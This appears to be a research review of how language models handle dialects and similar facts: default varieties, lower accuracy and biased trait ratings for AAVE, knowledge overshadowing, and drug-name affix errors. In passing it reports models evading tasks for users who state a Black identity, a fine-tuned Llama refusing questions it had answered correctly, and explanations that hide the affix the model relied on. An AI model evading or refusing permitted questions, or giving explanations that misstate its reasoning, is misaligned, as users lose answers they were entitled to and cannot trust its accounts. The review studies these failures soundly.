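Behavioural tests examine how models respond when people write in a less common variety or ask for one. Models often shift into the dominant variety, and they solve fewer problems when the question is in dialect. A model can also recognise a dialect accurately and rate the writer differently because of it.

### Drift to the dominant variety

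European and Brazilian Portuguese differ in vocabulary (a bus is an *autocarro* in Lisbon and an *ônibus* in São Paulo), forms of address and some grammar. Brazilian text is far more common in training data. *P3B3* (Ferreira, Vieira and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models write European or Brazilian Portuguese. Two language experts wrote 74 conversations on everyday topics, each with two to six user messages and no wording that would give away either variety. Twenty models responded to the conversations three times, once with no instruction, once with an opening request for Brazilian Portuguese and once with an opening request for European Portuguese.

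Gemini 3 Flash, itself a language model, then rated how Brazilian or European each answer was. On a sample of answers, its agreement with two human experts (a weighted kappa of 0.81) was higher than the experts' agreement with each other (0.69). These are the average ratings for eight of the models, where 0 is fully Brazilian and 100 is fully European:

| Model | No instruction | Asked for Brazilian | Asked for European |
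|---|---|---|---|
| Sabiá-4 | 8.1 | 4.6 | 87.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 10.4 | 7.9 | 32.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.6 | 10.6 | 47.7 |
| Gervásio 8B | 12.7 | 11.1 | 46.6 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 35.1 | 12.2 | 86.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 49.2 | 7.3 | 98.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.7 | 4.1 | 99.8 |
| AMALIA 9B | 91.2 | 34.8 | 95.9 |

Without an instruction, 14 of the 20 models scored below 25. Only Gemini and AMALIA, a model built for European Portuguese, scored above 50. Gemini was rating its own answers, but a separate classifier gave them almost the same scores. A score near 50, like Gemma's, could mean that the model alternates evenly between the varieties, that its answers mix them, or that its answers contain few distinctive words.

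Asking for European Portuguese raised every model's European score. With the request, 11 models scored above 80, but five stayed below 50. Experts often found Brazilian grammar with some European vocabulary in the weaker models' output. Models that began with a low score tended to become more Brazilian over the next two turns, while most that began with a high score kept writing European Portuguese.

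Sabiá-4, built for Brazilian Portuguese, shows that a model can default strongly to one variety in its output and still encode how it differs from another. Its score for European Portuguese rose from 8.1 to 87.2 when the prompt requested that variety, so the model must encode much of what distinguishes European Portuguese. Qwen3 8B, by contrast, stayed mostly Brazilian even when asked for European Portuguese. Overlap between the two varieties or too little European text in training could explain this.

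Ferreira and colleagues think that unbalanced training data probably causes the Brazilian default, but they didn't test this. The best hint in their results comes from two models adapted to European Portuguese. AMALIA's developers used European text in both pretraining and fine-tuning, and the model writes European Portuguese by default. Gervásio 8B's developers started from a Llama model and used European text only in fine-tuning, and the result has practically the same default as Llama 3.1 8B. This suggests that a little extra training can't easily undo an imbalance in pretraining, although the models differ in other ways.

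For English, *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* measured the imbalance in the training data. The researchers compiled 1,813 pairs of matching American and British forms and counted them in six pretraining corpora. Depending on the corpus, the American form made up an average of 73 to 87% of a pair's occurrences when the two differed in spelling, and 61 to 75% when they were different words. The researchers also examined 21 public datasets for later training stages. American forms were more common in all of them and made up 76% of occurrences overall.

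The models' predictions also favour American English. The researchers tested five model families, each before and after post-training (the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant), on pairs of sentences that differed only in one American or British form. The British sentence was less predictable for all ten models, even when both sentences had the same number of tokens. The gap was larger after post-training in every family.

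To see what models write, the study used a score based on phrases of two to five words. For each phrase g, it compares the frequency f in American and British books:

LR(g) = log₂(f_American(g) / f_British(g))

A positive value counts as evidence for American English and a negative one as evidence for British. Phrases that contain a form from the list of pairs get extra weight, and the text is labelled American if the total American evidence is greater than the British. This method correctly labelled 93% of a set of HuffPost and BBC news passages.

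Ten models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then answered questions in about 50 words. With a neutral request for English, 66 to 79% of the answers counted as American, depending on the model and the type of question. With a request for British English, the American share was 30 to 70%. It fell by 24 to 42 percentage points in seven models, but by only 3 to 8 points in the three smallest open models. One of those three, StableLM 2, comes from a British company. Its tokenizer splits every form on the list exactly as GPT-4's does.

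Some of the remaining American answers may be an artefact of the scoring. A 50-word answer may contain nothing distinctively British, but the method still has to classify it as British or American. Scoring short answers by British writers to the same questions would show how often this happens.

Data imbalance and output preference both fit the English results, and the imbalance could cause the preference, since a model trained on more instances of "color" than "colour" gives "color" a higher probability. But the only evidence for this is that the asymmetries point in the same direction. Testing it would require training copies of one model on different mixtures of American and British text, which neither study did.

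### Worse answers to questions in dialect

A model can respond in the right variety but still answer less accurately. Yang tested eight models, with and without step-by-step reasoning, on 1,200 problems in programming, logic, maths and planning, each written in both standard English and African American Vernacular English (AAVE). Accuracy was 1.5 to 5.7 percentage points lower on the AAVE versions across all 16 combinations of model and reasoning setting.

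With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5.5 solved 91.1% of the problems in standard English and 88.0% of those in AAVE. The gap is only 3.1 points, but the error rate rose by about a third, from 8.9% to 12.0%. The effect varied by subject. In maths, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 88.3% in standard English to 77.0% in AAVE, while Qwen3 8B did better on planning problems in AAVE (74.7%) than in standard English (68.9%).

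How the tokenizer splits dialect words when the model is running doesn't explain the accuracy gap. AAVE text needs about 0.07 more tokens per word, but when Yang made nine models read the problems one character at a time, the gap grew in five of them and shrank in four. The tokenizer could still have affected what the models learned, since they were trained on text split in the usual way.

Yang also looked for the cause in reward models, which score answers during post-training so that the main model learns to produce better ones. Ten of them scored the same correct answer to a problem in both varieties:

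Δr = r(standard problem, answer) − r(AAVE problem, answer)

Δr would average zero if the variety made no difference. The average was not zero for eight of the ten, but the direction of the difference depended on the subject. Across all ten, programming problems scored higher in standard English (+0.43), while logic and planning problems scored higher in AAVE (−0.08 and −0.14). These effects were all small relative to the spread of the scores.

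These differences are unlikely to explain the accuracy gap. Many training methods compare several answers to the same prompt, so a reward that is slightly lower for every answer to an AAVE question would have little effect on training. A bias against answers written in AAVE could do more harm, but this test didn't vary the dialect of the answer.

Yang's other reward test scored single tokens as answers to the question of what the greatest thing ever is. Tokens found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored higher than tokens found only in the standard texts, such as "Calculate" and "regardless". This may be weak evidence about dialect, since "Calculate" is an odd answer to the question in any variety.

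An older study found larger gaps. Zhou, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Disparities in LLM Reasoning Accuracy and Explanations*, had a language model convert exam questions and logic puzzles into African American English (AAE, another name for AAVE), using explicit rules for 11 grammatical features. They tested seven models from the GPT-4 generation. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy and the average drop across all seven:

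| Subject | GPT-4, standard | GPT-4, AAE | Average drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science and maths | 82.1% | 74.5% | 7.3 |
| Social science | 85.3% | 71.1% | 11.0 |
| Humanities | 80.4% | 68.7% | 10.3 |
| Logic puzzles | 63.8% | 62.0% | 3.8 |

Some of the drop may come from meaning lost in the conversion. When Zhou and colleagues converted the questions back into standard English, 93.7% of the meaning was preserved by their measure, but losing one detail can make an exam question unanswerable. The two studies used different problems and different models, so the smaller gaps in Yang's results don't prove that models have improved.

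The AAE questions also got less consistent answers and simpler explanations. All seven models' explanations scored 4.6 to 11.2 points higher on a 100-point reading-ease scale. Easier text isn't necessarily worse, and some of the change could come from the model adapting to the user's style, but the simplification is harder to defend when the answers are also wrong more often.

Better prompts recovered part of the lost accuracy. Zhou and colleagues combined several instructions, including one to answer as an expert teacher and one about recognising dialect. GPT-4's accuracy on AAE exam questions rose from 71.8% to 78.8%, and the gap between its scores on AAE and standard English questions shrank from 10.7 to 4.8 percentage points. Missing knowledge therefore doesn't fully explain GPT-4's lower accuracy on AAE questions without these instructions.

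Overlapping representations are a poor explanation for models' worse performance on AAVE, because Yang's probe could tell AAVE from standard English almost perfectly in models that still did worse on AAVE. Data imbalance is a better explanation. *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026) cites an estimate by Deas and colleagues that African American Language makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. AAVE is also harder for models to predict. In nine base models, Yang measured an average loss per token that was 0.56 nats higher for AAVE than for standard English, which corresponds to a perplexity about 1.75 times as high.

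Yang also computed gradients, the changes to a model's weights that training on a given text would produce. The gradients for the AAVE and standard versions of one problem were less alike (a cosine similarity of 0.35) than those for two unrelated problems in standard English (0.57). Yang takes this as a sign that models learn less readily from dialect. But randomly dropping 15% of the characters in a standard problem had almost the same effect (0.36), so the measure responds to any unusual spelling.

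The similarity of the two gradients also had almost no correlation (−0.01) with whether a model solved both versions of a problem, so unusual gradients don't predict where the model will fail. Yang trained no models, so we can't tell from the experiments when the gap arises or whether training on more AAVE text would close it.

### Judging people by their dialect

A model that recognises a dialect can also treat its speakers unfairly. The best-known evidence is *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, which Hofmann, Kalluri, Jurafsky and King published in *Nature* in 2024. They adapted the matched-guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners rate the same message in different dialects without knowing that dialect is being tested. They gave a model a tweet in AAVE or standard English and asked what a person who says such things is like.

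The models associated AAVE with more negative traits, such as "dirty" and "lazy", although the prompts never mentioned race. Hofmann and colleagues called this covert bias. When the prompts named African Americans, the models' stereotypes were comparatively positive, and Haq and Saldías note that this contrast was sharpest in models trained with human feedback. Larger models and models trained with human feedback were no less biased against the dialect.

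Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, asked whether the bias grows when a model compares two people directly, as it might when ranking job applicants. They used 2,019 AAVE tweets with human rewrites in standard English. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, first one at a time and then in pairs. Here are some of the average ratings from the paired test, with the standard version first and the AAVE version second:

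| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articulation | 3.8 → 3.0 | 3.5 → 2.9 | 3.3 → 1.8 |
| Intelligence | 3.0 → 2.6 | 3.1 → 2.8 | 2.9 → 2.3 |
| Incoherence | 1.9 → 3.1 | 2.8 → 2.2 | 1.8 → 3.2 |
| Stupidity | 1.2 → 1.9 | 1.7 → 2.1 | 2.0 → 2.8 |
| Laziness | 1.4 → 1.7 | 1.8 → 2.1 | 2.1 → 3.0 |

The models rated the AAVE version worse in 35 of the 36 comparisons (12 traits for each of three models), sometimes by very little. The exception was GPT-4o mini's rating for incoherence.

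To compare the two settings, Kondapally and colleagues used Cohen's d:

d = mean(rating of standard − rating of AAVE) / standard deviation of these differences

When the models rated tweets one at a time, most effects were small to moderate. Articulation had one of the largest, with d between 0.59 and 0.69 in all three models. In DeepSeek, the effects grew by 52% on average when the two versions appeared side by side.

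The increase in bias is less certain for Llama. It refused to rate about 40% of the single tweets but only 11% of the pairs, so its two sets of ratings partly cover different tweets. Other Llama models didn't consistently show more bias in the paired test when the prompt didn't name the dialects.

Naming the dialects made the bias worse in the paired test for DeepSeek and GPT-4o mini. By contrast, Hofmann and colleagues found more positive stereotypes when the prompt explicitly named a group of people. The results may differ because post-training taught models to be careful about named groups but not named dialects. The published prompt with dialect labels also puts the standard tweet first, so the order may have contributed to the increase in bias.

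Some of the bias may be a reaction to spelling. The rewrites changed "nite nite" to "Night night" and added punctuation, which could easily affect a rating for articulation. Spelling is a less convincing explanation for the laziness ratings. Misspelled tweets in standard English would make a good control.

Separating the varieties further wouldn't fix this kind of failure. A model has to detect some difference between two versions of a tweet to rate them differently, and Yang's probe shows that models encode this difference very clearly. DeepSeek's bias grew when the versions were put side by side, which makes the difference easier to notice. Moving Arabic dialects away from Modern Standard Arabic may help a model write them, but with AAVE the model also has to stop drawing conclusions about people from the difference.

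Kondapally and colleagues tried to remove the bias from Llama 3.1 8B by fine-tuning it to give each AAVE tweet the ratings it had originally given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, this reduced the bias for about half of the traits and increased it for others. In the paired test, the bias fell for four traits and rose for eight. The fine-tuning targeted only the ratings, so it may have left the underlying association in place.

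Haq and Saldías compared the effect of a user's dialect with the effect of a stated identity. They gave Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3-VL 8B the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked for a one-sentence response to each. In some prompts, the user claimed to be a Black, Singaporean or white man who worked as a sales executive. In others, the user made no such claim and wrote the instruction in AAVE, Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English) or standard English.

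Gemma failed to complete the task much more often for a user who claimed to be Black than for one who claimed to be white. Nearly all the failures were requests for more information or similar evasions, not refusals on safety grounds. Gemma failed far less often with the dialect instructions, but most of this improvement probably came from leaving out the personal introduction, because AAVE instructions led to slightly more evasions than standard English without a stated identity. These counts cast doubt on Haq and Saldías's interpretation that dialect avoids triggering safety training that reacts to explicit identity words. Qwen never refused, so this part of the study depends on one model.

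The other differences were small. Answers to users who stated a Black or Singaporean identity were less similar to the Wikipedia text than answers to the white user, by less than 0.01 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. They also scored slightly less negative in tone on a classifier. With dialect instructions, the tone was more negative, by 0.006 for AAVE and 0.016 for Singlish on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers wrote only one instruction per dialect, with the help of a language model, so the results may depend on the exact wording.

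The most likely explanation for the trait ratings is that the model learned from its training text to associate AAVE with negative judgements of its speakers. Neither Kondapally and colleagues nor Haq and Saldías looked for this association inside a model. Researchers could start by removing the direction that separates AAVE from standard English, then checking whether the model still understands the tweets and now rates the two versions alike.

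## Mistaking one entity or fact for a similar one

When two facts share most of their wording, a model asked about the rarer one may give the more common one instead. Zhang, Li and colleagues call this knowledge overshadowing in *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (2025). In their main example, a model is asked for a famous singer in North Korea and names Kim Jong Un, the country's leader. Such errors can occur even if every statement in the training data is true.

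### How a common fact overshadows a rare one

The definition of overshadowing uses two sets of statements, A and B, of which A is larger. Every statement contains the same shared tokens, plus a few distinctive tokens of its own, and each set has its own answer. Overshadowing occurs when the prompt contains the shared tokens and distinctive tokens from B, but the model gives A's answer.

Take "Happy New Year" and "Happy Groundhog Day". The shared token is "Happy", the distinctive ones are "New" and "Groundhog", and the answers are "Year" and "Day". A model that completes "Happy Groundhog" with "Year" has in effect ignored "Groundhog". The relative error rate is

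R = p(Year | Happy Groundhog) / p(Year | Happy New)

If these probabilities are 38% and 95%, R is 0.4. The division corrects for how well the model has learned the common phrase. Models that answer Egyptian prompts in Modern Standard Arabic may be making a similar mistake, but Zhang and colleagues didn't test dialects.

They relate R to three quantities. The relative popularity P is the number of statements in A divided by the number in B. The relative length L is the number of shared and distinctive tokens together, divided by the number of distinctive ones. In "A famous singer in North Korea is", only "singer" is distinctive and the other six tokens are shared, so L is 7. The third quantity, S, is the size of the model. With the other two fixed, each has the same kind of effect on the error rate:

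R = α log(P/P₀)

R = β log(L/L₀)

R = γ log(S/S₀)

The Greek letters and subscripted values are constants fitted to the data. Because of the logarithm, increasing the number of common statements per rare one from two to four raises R as much as increasing it from 50 to 100. The law can't hold indefinitely, because R can't rise much above 1 once the model has learned the common facts.

Zhang and colleagues fitted these curves by training ten models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters on sentences of random tokens, with P between 2 and 100 and L between 1 and 100. They used the curves to predict the error rates of models fine-tuned on invented facts in ordinary English, such as when or where an event took place. The predictions were off by 8.0% of the true rate on average, or about 4 percentage points if the true rate is 50%.

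That is accurate, but the researchers had set the imbalance in the fine-tuning data themselves. Nobody can count every way a fact is stated in real training text, so the law can't yet predict how often a model will confuse two actual people. The evidence from existing models is mostly examples. Asked who wrote "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", DeepSeek-V3 named Kaplan, the lead author of a better-known paper on scaling laws, instead of Yi Tay. GPT-4o correctly answered that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive, but answered 50% when the question described the box at length. Zhang and colleagues attribute the change to the description's greater relative length. The longer question also looks more like the textbook version, in which the cat starts out alive.

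### Recovering the rare fact

Their remedy, CoDA, changes how the model picks its next token and needs no training. It masks one token of the prompt at a time and compares the model's predictions with and without it, to find the token that the model is neglecting. If X is the full prompt and X′ is the prompt without that token, each candidate answer y gets the score

score(y) = log p(y | X) − log p(y | X′)

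Suppose Kim Jong Un has a probability of 0.4 with "singer" in the prompt and 0.5 without it, while an actual singer has 0.1 and 0.01. Kim scores log(0.4/0.5) = −0.22, and the singer scores log(0.1/0.01) = 2.30. CoDA picks the singer, even though Kim is more likely in both cases. To exclude nonsense, CoDA considers only tokens with at least 1% of the top candidate's probability.

In Llama 2 7B, CoDA raised accuracy on the researchers' questions about the time of events from 41.4% to 65.0%. On a test where a supplied text contradicts what the model has learned, accuracy rose from 8.5% to 26.8%. These gains indicate that the model often had the information it needed but failed to use it. Scores on general benchmarks changed slightly in both directions. CoDA was less successful at predicting errors, with an accuracy of 18 to 53% depending on the task and model. Asking the models whether they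 were confident predicted errors far less accurately, at about 5% or less.

### How overshadowing develops in training

In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) used a set of methods they call PhantomCircuit to track the effect during training. They trained four Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, on random-token prompts with four shared tokens and one distinctive one. The relative error rate often rose to nearly 100% early in training and eventually fell to zero.

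Huang and colleagues attribute this to the training loss, most of which comes from the common facts at first. Training therefore mainly improves the model's predictions for those facts until the model has learned them. The rare facts then make up more of the remaining loss, and training shifts towards them. The two curves fit this explanation across model sizes. Giving the rare facts extra weight in the loss from the start would test it directly, but the researchers didn't try that.

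Overshadowing started earlier but also ended sooner in larger models and when the common facts were more popular. This seems to contradict the law, in which both factors make the error worse. Part of the difference comes from how the experiments were designed. Huang and colleagues kept the total amount of data fixed, so a higher ratio of common to rare statements left fewer rare facts to learn, whereas Zhang and colleagues used the same number of rare facts at every ratio. It also matters when the error is measured, because a large model can have a higher error rate than a small one early in training and a lower one later. The law may therefore describe models at one stage of training.

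With more data, overshadowing also began earlier, but recovery came later. Huang and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models still make these errors because their training text is too large and varied for them to learn every rare fact properly. That is plausible, but the largest dataset in the study had only 26 million tokens.

They also looked for the circuit involved, which is a small subset of the model's components and connections that largely determines its behaviour on a task. They ran pairs of prompts that differed only in the distinctive token, scored each connection by how much the difference between the two runs affected the model's preference for the right answer, and removed the connections with low scores.

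The circuits differed in how much attention they gave the distinctive token. With five tokens in the prompt, an attention head (one of several units in an attention block) that spread its attention evenly would give each token 20%. As the model recovered from overshadowing, heads that gave the distinctive token more than 20% appeared in the circuit. Some of these heads disappeared when overshadowing got worse. In one case, a head in layer 5 passed its information to the MLP of the same layer, and at that point the rare answer overtook the common one.

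*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a model on facts it did not know reduced its attention to the key entities in a question. The resulting errors spread more to other tasks with similar wording than to tasks with similar meaning.

Huang and colleagues then tried to correct wrong answers by pruning a 410-million-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on made-up facts. For each prompt, they searched for the number of connections that most favoured the rare answer. In one example, the full model gave the common answer a probability of 91.9% and the rare one 6.7%. After pruning, the common answer fell to 2.1% and the rare one rose to 51.0%.

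The paper shows a few successes with pruning but reports no overall success rate. The search chose circuits that favoured the rare answer, so some improvement was likely from the start. Showing that pruning removes the cause of overshadowing would require choosing a circuit on some prompts and testing it on others.

### Choosing between two similar scientists

Larger and newer models also confuse similar people. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) wrote short biographies that fit two similar scientists, then added a fact that ruled out one of them. In their example, a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity" could be Enrico Fermi but not Albert Einstein. The models had to pick the right name without searching the web.

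Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.50% to 37.23% for eight configurations of GPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek models. Missing knowledge can't explain all the errors, because many remained even when the model correctly answered separate questions about the relevant facts. In those cases, the model could recall what distinguished the two scientists but didn't apply it when choosing between them.

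Hu and colleagues explain the errors with a theorem. If a prompt activates a common association and a rare one, the odds of the wrong answer are at least roughly

p(wrong)/p(right) ≳ [π(common)/π(rare)] × [p(wrong | common)/p(right | rare)]

where π is how often each association occurs in the training data. But the theorem assumes that the rest of the prompt doesn't change the relative weight of the two associations. In other words, it assumes that the model ignores the deciding fact, which is most of what it is meant to explain. The best configuration was right 97.5% of the time, so the assumption must usually fail for that model. The researchers expect it to fail when the training data often discuss both candidates together, because the model can then learn how they differ.

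### Drug names with a shared ending

People confuse similar names too. *Patient Safety in Medication Nomenclature* (Bryan, Aronson and colleagues, 2015) attributes up to one in four medication errors to drug names that look or sound alike, such as mercaptamine and mercaptopurine. Some of the similarity is deliberate. The World Health Organization assigns standard affixes, often endings, to classes of drugs, so many penicillins end in "-cillin".

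Mo, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *What's in a Name?*, tested how far language models rely on these affixes. For each of 653 real drugs, they replaced the affix, the rest of the name or both with invented syllables. Ampicillin, for instance, could become "dimicillin". With p as the probability that the model picks the right definition, they computed

affix score = [p(real affix only) − p(nothing real)] / [p(real name) − p(nothing real)]

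If the real name gets 0.9, the name with only a real affix 0.7 and the fully invented name 0.1, the affix score is 0.6/0.8 = 0.75. Similar scores measure the contribution of the rest of the name and of the whole name. The researchers then sorted the drugs by which score was clearly highest. These are the counts for a multiple-choice test with three models of about seven billion parameters, one of them (Meditron) trained for medicine:

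| Model | No reliable signal | Whole name | Affix | Rest of name or mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 | 384 | 115 | 120 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5 | 250 | 157 | 206 | 40 |
| Meditron 3 | 242 | 152 | 204 | 55 |

For 45 to 51% of the drugs for which a model had a reliable signal, that signal depended mainly on the affix. That did little harm in this test because the wrong definitions came from unrelated drugs, so knowing the class was enough to answer correctly. A test with wrong definitions taken from drugs of the same class would show how often the models confuse closely related drugs.

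When asked open questions, OLMo described antazoline, an antihistamine, with the mechanism of naphazoline, a decongestant. It also credited seliciclib with targets, clinical trials and evidence of effectiveness that belong to other drugs ending in "-ciclib". Antazoline and seliciclib both had high affix scores on these questions. OLMo correctly described minocycline and zolpidem, which had high scores for the whole name. These four cases are illustrations, and the study doesn't estimate how often models confuse real drugs.

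Mo and colleagues examined 70 answers that treated an invented drug as real. They traced at least some of the claims in 55 of these answers (78.56%) to real drugs. Most answers that accepted an invented drug expressed no uncertainty.

The results partly fit knowledge overshadowing, in which the shared part of a phrase determines the answer when the specific fact is rare. In the multiple-choice test, drugs that appeared less often in OLMo's training text had higher affix scores, though the correlation was weak (−0.21). The correlation was not significant in the open questions.

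Mo and colleagues confirmed that the affix affects the answer by intervening on hidden states in OLMo and Qwen. They ran a fully invented name through the model and replaced one hidden state at a time with the corresponding state from a name with a real affix, which made the answer that matched the affix more likely. The effect was strongest at the end of the drug name in roughly layers 2 to 10, and at the last token of the prompt in later layers. For drugs where the model's answer depended on the affix, hidden states from a made-up name with the right affix worked nearly as well as those from the real name.

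The models' explanations rarely mentioned the affixes. On 70 real drugs for which its answers depended on the affix, Qwen chose the right definition 51 times but referred to the affix in only three of its explanations. A doctor reading the other 48 explanations couldn't tell that the model had relied on the affix.

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model, on the records of 277 patients in north-west England. An experienced clinician reviewed the model's advice. The researchers counted 178 failures, of which 25 were factual and five concerned what a medicine contains. Three of those five involved Monomil XL, a brand of the heart drug isosorbide mononitrate. The model implied that it contained clopidogrel in one case, that it was a calcium channel blocker in another, and that it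 was an opioid in the third.

The model gave three different answers, which suggests that it hadn't learned the brand and was guessing. If a single similar drug had overshadowed the right one, the model would probably have given the same wrong answer each time. Most of its other errors came from misjudging the patient's situation, so confusion over names was a small part of the problem. The clinician judged that about 92% of all the failures would have caused at most mild harm if someone had followed the advice. Normand and colleagues suggest having the system look up each medicine in an official database, which could catch errors about ingredients without relying on the model's memory.

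### Errors that look like correct recall

Researchers have also tried to catch false answers by training probes on a model's hidden states. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue that this works reliably for only one kind of error. If a model has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston and gives her birthplace as Portland, the error is unassociated, because the answer has no strong link to her. If it gives Barack Obama's birthplace as Chicago instead of Honolulu, the error is associated, because the model has learned a real connection between Obama and Chicago.

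To separate associated from unassociated wrong answers, researchers asked Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B for the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata, a public database. They then blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's predictions changed. A wrong answer counted as associated if the change was larger than the average change for correct answers. Of Llama's 8,787 wrong answers, 1,406 were associated and 7,381 unassociated.

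The table shows how well five signals distinguished each kind of error from correct answers. The scores are AUCs, so 0.5 is no better than guessing:

| Signal | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of the name | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Hidden state of the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
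| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the person | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

Every signal was much better at detecting unassociated errors than associated ones. Asking the same question several times and checking whether the answers agreed had the same weakness, with AUCs of about 0.62 for associated errors and 0.84 for unassociated ones.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that the hidden states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the person, not whether the answer is true. Associated errors resemble correct answers partly by definition, since an error counts as associated only if it depends on the name more than the average correct answer does. This makes the attention results less informative. But when the researchers also corrupted the hidden states of the name and of the last token, both kinds of answer again depended on the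 same components.

Associated errors mostly concern well-known people. Cheang and colleagues divided the people into three groups by Wikipedia page views. In the most popular group, associated errors made up about 29% of Llama's wrong answers, compared with about 1% in the least popular group. A detector that performs well on obscure people could therefore do much worse on the people users ask about most.

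Training the model to refuse such questions has the same problem. After Llama learned to refuse questions that led to unassociated errors, it refused 82% of new questions of that kind. It also refused 28% of the questions that led to associated errors and 29.5% of those it had previously answered correctly, so it couldn't distinguish these two groups. When Llama was trained on associated errors instead, its refusal rate for them rose to only 33%.

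*HACK* (2025) gives some reason for optimism, because its probes could detect errors that models make despite knowing the right answer, across different kinds of prompts. But these errors are not the same as associated ones, since a model can connect Obama with Chicago whether or not it knows that he was born in Honolulu.

Internal signals of error are probably least reliable when the wrong answer is closest to the right one. Sakata and colleagues found that hidden states often show which of several similar entities a name refers to. But a model can identify the right person and still recall the wrong fact. If it attributes naphazoline's effects to antazoline, much of what it recalls may be true of both drugs, so a probe would have little to detect.

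This goes a step beyond the evidence, because Cheang and colleagues grouped errors by how much they depended on the person's name, not by how similar the wrong answer was to the right one. A direct test would group a model's wrong answers by that similarity and compute an AUC for each group. Until someone runs that test, an outside check such as a drug database is safer than a probe for telling close alternatives apart.
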